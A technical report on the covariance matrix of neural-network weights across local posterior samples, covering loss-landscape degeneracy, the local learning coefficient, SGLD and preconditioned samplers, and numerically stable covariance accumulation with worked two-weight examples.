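# The covariance matrix of a neural network's weights across posterior samples, and what its eigenvalues say about the loss landscape

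## Posterior samples of a network's weights and what their covariance describes

A neural network computes outputs from its inputs using a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the loss, which measures the network's error on a set of examples, is low. Training stops at one setting of the weights, but many nearby settings usually perform about as well. A researcher can study the trained network by sampling these nearby settings and comparing them. Some combinations of weights vary widely across the sample, while others stay nearly fixed. The weight covariance matrix records this variation. Each eigenvector of the matrix is a direction in which the weights can vary, and its eigenvalue is the sample's variance in that direction.

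The covariance of a network's weights across posterior samples is mainly of interest to researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside trained networks. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) argues that many of a network's parameters take no part in the computation and obscure the structure of those that do. Its simplest example is the attention head, a component of the transformer networks behind language models. A head contains two matrices that affect the output only through their product. Infinitely many pairs of matrices give the same product, so the entries of either matrix depend partly on chance in training. Combinations of weights that can vary freely play no part in the computation, and finding them all would leave researchers with less to explain. However,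 two settings of the weights with equal loss can still compute different functions if they make their errors on different examples, so Bushnaq and colleagues prefer a loss that measures departure from the trained network's own outputs.

### The local posterior

Let w be the vector of all d weights in the network, and let L(w) be the average loss over n training examples. L is often called the "loss landscape" because it assigns a height to every point in a d-dimensional space. The trained weights, w*, lie at or near the bottom of one of its basins.

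The natural object to sample is the set of weights whose loss exceeds that of w* by less than some tolerance. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, start from this set and make two changes to it. In a space of so many dimensions a region with a sharp edge is hard to work with, so they replace the edge with an exponential factor that fades smoothly as the loss rises. That factor still favours every low-loss region in the landscape, including ones far from the network under study, so they multiply it by a Gaussian centred on w*. The result is the local posterior, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, write as

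p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ L(w) − γ|w − w*|²/2 ).

The inverse temperature nβ sets how strongly the distribution favours low loss, and the localisation strength γ sets how strongly it pulls samples towards the trained weights. Only this pull acts in directions that don't affect the loss, so the variance in those directions is 1/γ.

The word "posterior" comes from Bayesian statistics. When L is the average negative log-probability that the network assigns to the correct outputs, exp(−nL) is the probability of the training data given the weights. Multiplying it by a prior over weights, here the Gaussian, gives the posterior for β = 1, up to a constant. A smaller β "tempers" the posterior, which spreads it out. Lau and colleagues use β = 1/log n, which makes nβ about 4,600 for 50,000 examples. Physicists call the exponential factor the Boltzmann distribution, with the loss in place of energy.

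The local posterior of a real network has no closed form, so researchers explore it with a sampler, an algorithm that moves through weight space and spends time in each region roughly in proportion to its probability. One run of the sampler is called a chain, and each weight setting recorded from it is called a draw.

### Covariance and the axes of a cloud

Each draw is a point in d-dimensional space, and together the draws form a cloud. The weight covariance matrix Σ is d × d, and its entry in row i and column j is the average, over the draws, of (wᵢ − mean of wᵢ)(wⱼ − mean of wⱼ). The diagonal entries are the variances of single weights. An off-diagonal entry is positive if two weights tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls.

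Σ also gives the variance in directions that mix many weights. For any unit vector v, the variance of the cloud along v is vᵀΣv. An eigenvector of Σ is a vector that the matrix only rescales, Σv = sv, and the eigenvalue s is the variance along it. The top eigenvector is the direction of greatest variance, and each later one is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all those before it. If the cloud is an ellipsoid, the eigenvectors point along its axes, and the lengths of the axes are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues.

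Statisticians call this principal component analysis, and scientists in other fields have long applied it to posterior samples. *Constraining the last 7 billion years of galaxy evolution* (2012) applies it to draws of the parameters of a galaxy-formation model, keeping enough of the leading axes to cover at least 90% of the variance. In posterior samples, the low-variance axes that most users of the technique discard matter as much as the leading ones, because a parameter that hardly varies in the posterior is one the observations constrain well. With a million weights, Σ has a trillion entries, so software such as Timaeus' *devinterp.slt package* computes only a few eigenvalues.

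### A valley in two weights

Suppose a network has two weights and the loss L = (w₁ + w₂)²/2. The loss is zero along the line w₁ = −w₂, which forms the flat floor of a valley. Let the trained weights be (0, 0), and take nβ = 12 and γ = 1.

Typical draws from the local posterior are (0.9, −0.7), (−1.1, 0.8), (0.3, −0.4) and (−0.2, 0.5). They scatter along the valley and stay close to its floor. The point (0.7, 0.7) is exactly as far from the trained weights as (0.7, −0.7), but its loss is 0.98 instead of zero, and the posterior makes it about 128,000 times less likely. The covariance matrix is

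| | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **w₁** | 0.52 | −0.48 |
| **w₂** | −0.48 | 0.52 |

Multiplying the matrix by (1, −1) gives (1, −1), so the direction along the valley floor is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, which is the maximum, 1/γ, that localisation allows. Multiplying it by (1, 1) gives (0.04, 0.04), so the direction across the valley is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.04. These eigenvalues are variances, so the cloud of samples is √(1/0.04) = 5 times as long as it is wide.

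The variances of the individual weights, 0.52 each, don't distinguish the valley from a shallow round bowl with loss (w₁² + w₂²)/26, which gives each weight the same variance. Only the off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix do. Holding one weight fixed doesn't reveal the valley either. With w₂ fixed at zero, the variance of w₁ falls to 0.077, so w₁ looks rather tightly constrained, even though it can move a long way if w₂ moves with it.

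In fitted models, valleys usually seem to run at an angle to the parameter axes. Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, examined 17 published models of processes such as metabolism and circadian rhythm. For each parameter, they divided the width of the low-error ellipsoid with all other parameters fixed by its width with the others free. This ratio is 1 if an axis of the ellipsoid lies along the parameter, and 0.38 for the two-weight valley. Very few parameters in the 17 models had a ratio near 1. The same line of work introduced the terms "stiff" for directions along which the error rises steeply and "sloppy" for directions along which it hardly rises. This report calls sloppy directions "loose".

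### Curvature, degeneracy and volume

Near a minimum w*, stiffness is the curvature of the loss, which is described by the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives at w*. The slope is zero at w*, so a small displacement u raises the loss by approximately uᵀHu/2. The eigenvalues h of H are the curvatures along its eigenvectors. In the two-weight valley, every entry of H is 1, and the curvatures are 2 across the valley and 0 along it. For a quadratic loss, Σ has the same eigenvectors as H, and the variance along each one is 1/(nβh + γ), so variance is lowest where curvature is highest.

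The level floor of the valley is an example of degeneracy, which means that the weights can move along some directions or curves without changing the loss, or with the loss rising more slowly than quadratically. The Hessian cannot detect this slower rise. For example, the one-weight loss L = w⁴ has zero curvature at its minimum, just as a level floor does, but it rises on both sides.

The local learning coefficient, or LLC, covers both cases by measuring volume instead of curvature. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near w* whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε goes to zero, V(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, in some cases with an extra logarithmic factor, and the exponent λ is the LLC. For the round bowl L = (w₁² + w₂²)/2, the low-loss region is a disc of area 2πε, so λ = 1. For the valley, it is a strip of width 2√ε with an area of about 4√ε within distance 1 of the trained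 weights, so λ = 1/2. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 therefore shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 and the strip's by a factor of 10.

When the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each direction, the exponent λ is the sum of each direction's contribution. A quadratic direction adds 1/2, a direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power adds 1/4, and an unused direction adds nothing (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*). If all d directions are quadratic, λ is d/2, and any degeneracy lowers it. If every direction is either quadratic or completely flat, λ is half the number of nonzero Hessian eigenvalues. That equality fails elsewhere. Lau and colleagues give the example L = w₁²w₂⁴, which is zero on both axes, so its minima form a cross. At the centre of the cross, every entry of the Hessian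 is zero, but λ is 1/4.

Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves the LLC, λ, unchanged, but such a change can drastically alter the eigenvalues of Σ and H. Waterfall, Casey and colleagues give an example in *The sloppy model universality class and the Vandermonde matrix*, where they consider fitting a polynomial to data. The curvatures spread over many orders of magnitude if the parameters are the coefficients of 1, x, x² and so on, but every curvature is 1 if they are the coefficients of a suitable set of orthogonal polynomials, even though the curves and the data are the same. A spectrum of stiff and loose directions therefore depends partly on how the network's designers chose to parameterise it.

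### Regular and singular models

Classical statistics has a complete theory for regular models. A model is regular if different parameters always give different predictions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. Any other model is singular. The Fisher matrix contains the average products of the derivatives of the model's log-probabilities with respect to its parameters, and it measures how fast the predictions change as the parameters move. *Notes on Transversality and Statistical Degeneracies in Distributional Models* (2026) remarks that a zero eigenvalue means the model is locally flat in some direction, and no amount of data can locate the right parameter value along it.

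The two-weight valley comes from a singular model, a line through the origin with slope w₁ + w₂. The weights (0, 0) and (1, −1) give the same line. This singularity is mild, and rewriting the model with the single parameter s = w₁ + w₂ removes it.

Neural networks are singular for similar reasons. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), a very common hidden unit, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the weights and bias leading into a ReLU by a positive number α, and dividing the weights leading out of it by α, leaves the network's function unchanged. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) uses this symmetry to prove that ReLU networks are singular. Differentiating with respect to α shows that the derivatives of the output with respect to these parameters satisfy the same linear relation for every input. The rows of the Fisher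 matrix therefore satisfy it too, so the matrix has a zero eigenvalue. Where the network matches the true distribution exactly, the Hessian also has a zero eigenvalue. The proof needs only one hidden unit with a nonzero incoming weight or bias.

Rescaling accounts for only part of the degeneracy. Murfet and colleagues also estimated the learning coefficient, the counterpart of the LLC for the whole weight space, for a small ReLU network with 21 weights. A regular model of that size would have a coefficient of 10.5. Excluding the directions along which the loss is constant, and treating the rest as quadratic, lowers the prediction to 8. The estimate was less than a tenth of that, so the loss was far from quadratic even along the directions that affected it.

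### Reading variance as stiffness

We infer that directions with large variance are loose and those with small variance are stiff. This inference is exact in the two-weight valley. In other cases, it is reliable only if the basin is close enough to quadratic, there are enough draws, and the draws actually come from the local posterior.

If the loss is quadratic, the cloud of samples is Gaussian, and its centre and covariance matrix describe it completely. Lau and colleagues write that for singular models the posterior is "decidedly *not* Gaussian". The covariance matrix still has eigenvalues, but a curved or cross-shaped cloud can have the same ones as an ellipsoid. For a 48-parameter model of cell signalling, Waterfall and colleagues report that principal component analysis of low-error samples gives a spectrum similar to the Hessian's, even though the loose directions bend into curved surfaces.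 For the same model, however, Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues (2007) found in *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* that the quadratic approximation greatly overstated the uncertainty of a prediction compared with sampling. They attribute such gaps to higher-order terms, which determine how far the parameters can go in a loose direction because the quadratic term there is small by definition. Moderate curvature of the basin seems to affect the exact widths of the loose directions more than the broad division into stiff and loose.

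The number of draws sets a harder limit, because K draws can spread out in at most K − 1 directions around their average. With 1,000 draws of a million weights, at least 999,001 eigenvalues are zero regardless of the loss, and those directions could be mistaken for infinitely stiff ones. Successive draws from a chain are also correlated, which is usually measured by the autocorrelation time. Heber, Trstanova and Leimkuhler (2020), in *TATi-Thermodynamic Analytics ToolkIt*, describe this as the number of steps until the sampled values decorrelate. If it is 100 steps, a chain of 10,000 draws estimates an average about as well as 100 independent draws.

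A sampler can also draw many samples from the wrong region. In Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, Ji and colleagues found that the usual sampler, at standard settings, moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the localisation was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the draws reflected little besides its Gaussian pull. The variance of such draws is close to 1/γ in both stiff and loose directions.

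## Drawing the samples with Langevin dynamics

Langevin dynamics began as a physical model of a small particle suspended in a fluid. A force pushes the particle toward lower potential energy while collisions with molecules move it at random, and over a long time its position follows the Boltzmann distribution. Samplers for neural networks treat the weight vector as the particle's position and the loss as its potential energy. The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which estimates the force from a small random batch of training examples. According to *Control Variates for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2017), Lamberton and Pagès introduced the method in 2002, and Welling and Teh popularised it in 2011.

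### One step of SGLD

Let u = w − w* be the displacement from the trained weights. A chain starts at u = 0, and each step replaces u with

u′ = u − (η/2)[nβ ∇L(u) + γu] + √η ξ.

Here η is the step size, ∇L(u) is the gradient of the loss at w* + u, and ξ is a vector of d independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The loss term in the brackets pushes the weights towards lower loss, and the localisation term pulls them back towards w*. Without the noise, the chain would be ordinary gradient descent and settle at the bottom of the basin.

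The noise has standard deviation √η because random moves partly cancel. After k steps, a steady gradient moves the weights a distance proportional to kη, while the noise adds a variance of kη. Halving η and doubling the number of steps therefore leaves the balance between gradient and noise almost unchanged. Some authors write the step size as δ = η/2, so published values can differ by a factor of two.

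| Setting | Effect of a larger value |
|---|---|
| Step size η | The chain moves faster but samples less accurately, and above a limit it diverges |
| Inverse temperature nβ | Draws stay closer to low loss, but a stable chain needs smaller steps |
| Localisation strength γ | Draws stay closer to w*, and no variance can exceed a lower ceiling, 1/γ |
| Batch size m | The gradient estimate is less noisy, but each step costs more |
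| Burn-in | The researcher discards more of the early steps, which still depend on the starting point |
| Spacing of draws | Successive draws are less correlated, but each one takes more steps |
| Number of chains | There are more independent draws, and disagreement between chains reveals poor convergence |

*DevInterp* (Snell, Wind and colleagues, 2026), Timaeus' software library, gives an example with η = 0.001, nβ = 30 and four chains of 200 draws. Each chain's length is the number of draws times their spacing, plus the burn-in. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) uses 16 chains of 200 draws. It searches over η, nβ and γ and checks the loss traces, which record the loss at each step. It rejects settings if the traces have large spikes, do not level off or are strongly autocorrelated, or if different chains level off at different values.

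The documentation of Timaeus' `devinterp.optim` package calls this tuning "more of an art than a science". By default, γ is zero, so nothing limits the variance in directions that don't affect the loss. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that the estimated LLC of the same network changed steadily with the logarithm of γ, and concludes that comparisons between networks require identical settings.

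### The exact solution in a quadratic basin

In a quadratic basin, the directions of the Hessian's eigenvectors don't interact, so it is enough to follow the chain along one of them. If the curvature there is h, the gradient is hu, and the expression in brackets becomes au, where a = nβh + γ. The step is then

u′ = (1 − ηa/2)u + √η ξ.

Each step multiplies the displacement by ρ = 1 − ηa/2 and adds noise of variance η. If the variance before the step is s, the variance after it is ρ²s + η. The stationary variance is the value that a step leaves unchanged:

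s = η/(1 − ρ²) = 1/[a(1 − ηa/4)].

The local posterior's variance is 1/a, so SGLD overstates it by a factor of 1/(1 − ηa/4). This factor is close to 1 in loose directions and largest in stiff ones. When ηa reaches 4, ρ is −1, and each step moves the chain to the same distance on the opposite side of the basin. Above 4 the chain diverges, so the stiffest direction limits the step size for all the others.

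The multiplier ρ also determines how long the starting point affects the chain. After t steps, a fraction ρᵗ ≈ exp(−ηat/2) of the initial displacement remains, so the effect fades in about 2/(ηa) steps. This takes longest in loose directions, where a is smallest. These directions also have the largest variances, so estimating the leading eigenvalues of Σ takes the longest chains.

### One stiff direction and one loose direction

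In the two-weight valley with nβ = 12 and γ = 1, the curvature is 2 across the valley and 0 along it, so a is 25 across and 1 along. The chain is stable if η is below 4/25 = 0.16. With η = 0.04, the variance over many chains started at the trained weights grows as follows.

| Steps taken | Variance across the valley | Variance along the valley |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
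| 10 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Local posterior | 0.04 | 1.00 |

After one step, the cloud of samples is round and shows no valley. The variance across the valley soon settles at 0.053, which is a third too high because ηa = 1 in that direction. The variance along the valley takes about 100 steps to settle within about 1% of the right value.

Real networks have a much wider range of stiffness. If nβ is 4,600, the stiffest direction has curvature 10, and γ is still 1, then a is about 46,000 in the stiffest direction and 1 in an unused one. With η at 1/46,000, the starting point affects samples in the unused direction for about 92,000 steps. Estimating the variance there to within about 10% takes roughly 200 times as long, or 18 million steps. Raising γ to 100 makes sampling nearly 100 times faster, but it also lowers the maximum variance to 0.01 and gives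 directions with curvatures well below 0.02 nearly the same variance.

Published runs can be far shorter than this. Ji and colleagues report that ηγS/2, where S is the number of steps, was 0.000024 for their Pythia-1B chains at standard settings. This is the chain's length as a fraction of 2/(ηγ), the time needed in an unused direction, so the chains would have had to be about 42,000 times longer for localisation to take hold. In a typical update, the loss gradient's contribution was about 100,000 times smaller than the noise, so the chains were close to a pure random walk.

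Loss traces do not reliably reveal this problem. A direction with curvature h and variance s raises the average loss by hs/2. An unused direction has zero curvature, so it adds nothing to the average loss, whatever its variance. In the valley example, the average loss levels off after about three steps, when the variance along the floor is only an eighth of its final value.

### Noise from minibatches

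The calculation so far assumes exact gradients. SGLD estimates the gradient from m examples, and the error of this estimate acts as additional noise. Let c be the variance of the gradient along the chosen direction from one training example to another. The average over a batch has variance c/m, and the step multiplies the gradient by ηnβ/2, so each step adds a further variance of η²(nβ)²c/(4m). The stationary variance becomes

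s = [1 + η(nβ)²c/(4m)] / [a(1 − ηa/4)].

*The True Cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2017) shows that, for a Gaussian posterior, minibatches bias the chain's long-run variance but not its mean. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) uses a continuous-time approximation to reach the same conclusion for the full covariance matrix, finding that SGLD with a constant step size generally overestimates the posterior covariance.

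This inflation varies by direction. If the loss is a negative log-probability and the network's predicted probabilities match the data, c is approximately equal to the curvature h. Minibatch noise then adds a variance of at least ηnβ/(4m) in any stiff direction, where a is close to nβh, but adds nothing in an unused direction. It therefore sets a minimum for the smallest eigenvalues of Σ and hardly affects the largest. With the settings above and batches of 500, this minimum is 0.00005, more than twice the true variance of the stiffest direction, 0.000022. Minibatch noise and the step-size error together make the sampled variance in that direction 4.4 times too large. If the gradient noise and the Hessian have different eigenvectors, the noise can also rotate the eigenvectors of Σ.

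The noise also depends on where the chain is, because training examples differ in curvature as well as in slope. Wang, Ding and Huggins (2026), in *Accurate Large-sample Uncertainty Quantification using Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, take this into account by giving every example its own quadratic approximation at the minimum. They prove that the stationary covariance of the resulting chain satisfies an exact equation. With A = nβH + γI, where I is the identity matrix, it reads

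AΣ + ΣA = 2I + (η/2)[AΣA + (nβ)²C/m].

As η goes to zero, the solution approaches the correct covariance, A⁻¹. The matrix C is the covariance of the gradient across examples, averaged over the positions the chain visits. It equals the covariance at the minimum plus a term that grows with Σ and with the differences in curvature between examples. That term matters most for directions in which few examples have curvature. If only one example in 1,000 has any curvature in a stiff direction and the batch size is 500, the equation gives an infinite variance once ηa reaches about 1.3, well below the usual limit of 4.

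Wang and colleagues also bound the error of their approximation. For a small enough scalar step size, the relative error in the covariance is at most a constant times the square root of the step size. The proof requires each example's loss to be convex and smooth, and the average loss to be strongly convex, meaning its curvature is everywhere above some positive number. The localisation term can add curvature in flat directions, but it doesn't make a neural network's loss on each example convex.

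Outside these conditions, the evidence is experimental and comes from stochastic gradient descent (SGD) without added noise. On simulated count data at a learning rate of 0.1, the covariance error was 0.030 for the new equation and 0.237 for the continuous-time approximation. The equation also stayed accurate at larger learning rates for a network with hidden layers of two and three units. Solving it requires d × d matrices, so for a large network it can help explain the errors but is not a practical way to correct them.

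Welling and Teh originally dealt with the minibatch error by shrinking the step size η during the run. The variance added by minibatches falls as η², while the injected variance falls only as η, so the error disappears as η approaches zero. However, smaller steps make the sampler move even more slowly along the loose directions, and Timaeus' implementation keeps η fixed. *Exploration of the (Non-)asymptotic Bias and Variance of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Vollmer, Zygalakis and Teh, 2015) derives a modified sampler that removes the minibatch error to first order in a fixed step size.

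*Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues, 2026) introduces a lattice sampler that instead moves every weight up or down by a fixed amount. The gradient affects only the probability of each direction, so a noisy gradient can't make a weight's move larger. In a regression with 50 parameters, SGLD's covariance error rose sharply as the step size grew, while the lattice sampler remained stable at every batch size. Minibatch noise still affects the covariances between the moves of different weights, so some distortion of Σ remains.

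### Preconditioning

Sampling is slow along loose directions because every direction shares one step size. Preconditioning replaces that step size with a matrix ηP, which multiplies the bracketed term and sets the covariance of the injected noise. If P is constant and the steps are small, the stationary covariance is still A⁻¹, so P changes only the speed of sampling. The ideal choice is P = A⁻¹, which makes the influence of the starting point fade equally fast in all directions, but A⁻¹ is the covariance matrix that the researcher is trying to measure.

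Heber and colleagues approximate the ideal by running several chains in parallel and rescaling each one with the covariance of the others' positions, typically updated every 1,000 steps. Large networks call for something cheaper. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, in the version that Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, test, keeps a running average vᵢ of the squared gradient for each weight and gives that weight the step size

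ηᵢ = η/(√vᵢ + κ),

where κ is a small constant. Weights with large gradients, which tend to be stiff or noisy, take small steps. The localisation pull and the injected noise scale in the same way, so the ceiling on the variance is still 1/γ.

Giving each weight its own step size can help when weights differ in scale, as they may between layers. It doesn't help with the two-weight valley, because the gradients of w₁ and w₂ are always equal there, so both weights get the same step size. The valley runs diagonally, and separate step sizes can only stretch the space along the weight axes.

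RMSProp preconditioning can also change the sampled covariance. P varies with vᵢ as the chain moves, so an exact sampler needs a correction term. Heber and colleagues include one, but Hitchcock and Hoogland's algorithm doesn't. Leaving it out probably causes little error if the running average is slow. Preconditioning also makes step-size and minibatch errors smaller for weights with large gradients and larger for weights with small ones. For a weight that receives no gradient, vᵢ decays to zero and the step size rises to η/κ. The weight's variance should be 1/γ but becomes 1/[γ(1 − ηγ/(4κ))], which is much too large if κ is too small. The chain diverges if κ is below ηγ/4.

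### Momentum and Metropolis corrections

Underdamped Langevin samplers give each weight a momentum, which helps the chain keep moving along a valley floor. Heber and colleagues recommend a scheme called BAOAB, after the order of its operations. It updates the momentum with half a step of the gradient (B), moves the weights half a step (A), and applies friction and random noise to the momentum (O). It then moves the weights another half step (A) and updates the momentum with another half step of the gradient (B).

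With exact gradients in a quadratic basin, BAOAB gives the correct variance of the weights at any stable step size. In a classification problem with three parameters, its error after a million steps was too small to distinguish from statistical noise, unlike SGLD's. If the friction suits the loosest direction, the number of steps it needs grows with the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest a, so a ratio of 46,000 requires hundreds of steps instead of 92,000.

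Minibatches reduce this advantage because their noise builds up in the momentum when friction is low. Adaptive Langevin samplers adjust the friction during the run to compensate for this noise. *Quantifying the mini-batching error in Bayesian inference for Adaptive Langevin dynamics* (2021) shows that this removes the minibatch error completely if the covariance of the gradient noise is constant over the sampled region. This covariance varied substantially in the paper's examples, but the method still greatly reduced the error.

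Metropolis-corrected samplers treat each step as a proposal, which they accept or reject by comparing the posterior probabilities before and after the move. This makes the local posterior exactly stationary at any step size. SGLD omits the comparison because it requires the loss on the full dataset. Heber and colleagues add that Metropolis-corrected samplers do not always scale well with the number of weights.

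### A benchmark with known answers

Existing proofs that SGLD converges to the whole posterior assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that deep linear networks violate this assumption. Such a network multiplies its input by N matrices in turn, so its squared-error loss is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights. With two or more layers, the gradient can grow at least as fast as the cube of the distance.

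For example, if the loss is L = w⁴ and ηnβ = 0.01, a step without noise or localisation takes w to w − 0.02w³. A chain that starts at 5 moves towards the minimum, but one that starts at 11 diverges, going to about −16, then 61, then −4,400. Gaussian noise can be arbitrarily large, so a long enough chain will eventually land in the unstable region. Near the minimum, this may be so improbable that it never happens in practice. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore ask whether a sampler describes the neighbourhood of one minimum correctly, and they regard explaining its success there as an open theoretical problem.

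Deep linear networks make this testable because their exact LLCs are known. Hitchcock and Hoogland generated networks with about 100,000 to 100 million weights, placed at the most degenerate minima, and others with up to about 10,000 weights, placed at more typical minima. They ran one chain of 50,000 steps per network, discarded the first 90%, and estimated the LLC as nβ times the average rise in loss above the starting point. They compared plain SGLD with versions that use RMSProp-style and Adam-style preconditioning, and with two momentum samplers, SGHMC and SGNHT.

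All five samplers could reach an average error of about zero at some step size, but plain SGLD did so only at step sizes where a significant fraction of its runs failed numerically. The two preconditioned versions, RMSProp and Adam, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, varied less between runs, and more often ranked networks correctly by LLC. These advantages were clearest in networks with 1 million and 10 million weights. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSProp to Adam because its failures are obvious. Above a certain step size, RMSProp's loss trace spikes and its estimates exceed the theoretical maximum, d/2, by orders of magnitude, whereas Adam's accuracy declines gradually without a clear warning.

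At typical minima, by contrast, both preconditioned samplers systematically overestimated the LLC, and Hitchcock and Hoogland cannot explain why. SGHMC and SGNHT performed best across both kinds of minimum in the small networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland also tested attention heads in a four-layer transformer, where the true LLC is unknown, and found that RMSProp gave more consistent estimates than plain SGLD across step sizes, with fewer spikes in the loss. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) also found RMSProp better than plain SGLD on a deep linear network, and insensitive to κ and the averaging rate within a certain range.

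RMSProp preconditioning is therefore a reasonable default for estimating the LLC, but these results are weaker evidence about Σ. In a quadratic basin, each direction contributes nβhs/2 to the estimated LLC, so an unused direction contributes nothing even if its sampled variance is wrong by a factor of 1,000. A more direct test is to double the length of the chain. If the leading eigenvalues of Σ keep growing, the loose directions have not yet reached their stationary variance.

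## Accumulating the covariance matrix and extracting its leading eigenvectors

A researcher can save every draw and compute Σ at the end, or update a running estimate after each draw and then discard the draw. Updating keeps memory use constant however long the chains run, but it requires storing a d × d matrix, which is practical only for small networks.

### Running sums and Welford's update

The most direct method keeps two sums over the draws. One is r, the sum of the weight vectors w, and the other is R, the sum of the outer products wwᵀ. An outer product is the d × d matrix whose entry in row i and column j is wᵢwⱼ. After K draws, the covariance matrix is

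Σ = (R − rrᵀ/K) / (K − 1).

Dividing by K − 1 instead of K compensates for measuring deviations from the draws' own mean, which fits them slightly better than the true mean does. The choice scales all the eigenvalues by the same factor and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. Delve, a PyTorch library that analyses the outputs of a network's layers, uses running sums but divides by K.

B. P. Welford published an alternative in 1962. He presented it for sums of squares but, according to *Extending Sheldon M. Ross's Method for Efficient Large-Scale Variance Computation* (2024), also extended it to the sums of products that a covariance requires. His method keeps the mean of the draws so far, w̄, and the centred sum M, which is the sum of (w − w̄)(w − w̄)ᵀ. When the Kth draw arrives, the update is

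Δ = w − w̄
w̄′ = w̄ + Δ/K
M′ = M + Δ(w − w̄′)ᵀ,

where the primes mark the new values. At the end, Σ = M/(K − 1).

The last line uses both the old mean and the new one because each draw moves the mean, which changes all the earlier deviations. Moving the mean by Δ/K adds (K − 1)ΔΔᵀ/K² to the sum of the earlier deviations' outer products, and the new draw's own deviation adds (K − 1)²ΔΔᵀ/K². The total is (K − 1)ΔΔᵀ/K, which equals Δ(w − w̄′)ᵀ.

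Suppose a chain in the two-weight valley produces the draws (0.9, −0.7), (−0.3, 0.5) and (0.6, −0.7). The table shows what each method stores. For each matrix, it lists the (w₁, w₁), (w₁, w₂) and (w₂, w₂) entries, in that order.

| Draws so far | r | R | w̄ | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.9, −0.7) | 0.81, −0.63, 0.49 | (0.9, −0.7) | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | (0.6, −0.2) | 0.90, −0.78, 0.74 | (0.3, −0.1) | 0.72, −0.72, 0.72 |
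| 3 | (1.2, −0.9) | 1.26, −1.20, 1.23 | (0.4, −0.3) | 0.78, −0.84, 0.96 |

The running sums give w₁ a variance of (1.26 − 1.2²/3)/2 = 0.39, and Welford's method gives 0.78/2 = 0.39. Both methods also give w₂ a variance of 0.48 and the two weights a covariance of −0.42. The eigenvalues of this matrix are 0.857 and 0.013, and its top eigenvector is about 3° from the valley floor. Three draws are therefore enough to estimate the valley's direction closely, but they underestimate the eigenvalues, whose true values are 1 and 0.04.

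### Rounding errors

The two methods always agree in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make their results differ. Neural-network software often stores weights as float32 numbers, which have 24 binary digits of precision, or about seven decimal digits. The gaps between neighbouring float32 numbers grow with their size, and just above 0.25 they are about 3 × 10⁻⁸. A weight with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.0001 has a variance of 10⁻⁸, so its average square is 0.25000001. The nearest float32 number is 0.25, so subtracting the squared mean, also 0.25, gives a variance of zero.

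Suppose a weight takes the values 0.4999, 0.5 and 0.5001 in three draws. The sum of squares is 0.75000002, and the running-sum method subtracts 0.75 from it. Float32 numbers near 0.75 are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the computed difference must be a multiple of that. After division by 2, the computed variance can be 0 or 3 × 10⁻⁸, but not the correct 10⁻⁸. Welford's method squares deviations of about 0.0001 instead of values of about 0.5, and its answer is within about 0.1% of the correct one.

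Longer chains make the rounding error worse. After 1,000 draws of the same weight, the sum of squares is about 250, where float32 numbers are 0.000015 apart. The correct centred sum is 0.00001, so any one of the 1,000 roundings can be as large as the answer. The computed variance can even be negative. *Revisiting "What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-point Arithmetic"* (2020) reports that students used to learn never to compute a variance in single precision (float32). A covariance matrix with a negative variance on its diagonal has at least one negative eigenvalue, which can't be the variance of the draws in any direction.

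Reichel (2026) derives bounds on these errors in *2B2B or Not 2B2B*. The error from running sums grows as the square of the mean times the rounding unit, which is 6 × 10⁻⁸ in float32. Welford's error depends on the variance, not the mean. By this estimate, running sums in float32 are off by about 1% when a weight's mean is 400 times its standard deviation, and they lose all accuracy once the ratio exceeds about 4,000. In float64, which has 53 binary digits, that limit rises to a ratio of about 95 million.

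Reichel also tested the methods in float64 on data with standard deviation 1, shifted by up to 10¹². Running sums lost nine or ten decimal digits, while Welford's method reportedly kept full accuracy. The report of full accuracy can't be quite right at the largest shift, because float64 numbers near 10¹² are 0.0001 apart, so storing the shifted data already discards most of its digits. The comparison between the methods still holds.

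A simple remedy for posterior samples is to accumulate the displacements u = w − w* from the trained weights w*, instead of the weights themselves. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the covariance, and the draws usually scatter around w*, so the mean of u is seldom much larger than its standard deviation. *Accurate and consistent calculation of the mean and variance in Monte-Carlo simulations* (2022) uses the first observation as the constant, along with Kahan summation, which records the rounding error of each addition and corrects the next one. Kahan summation alone would not be enough, because without the shift the final subtraction would still cancel most of the digits.

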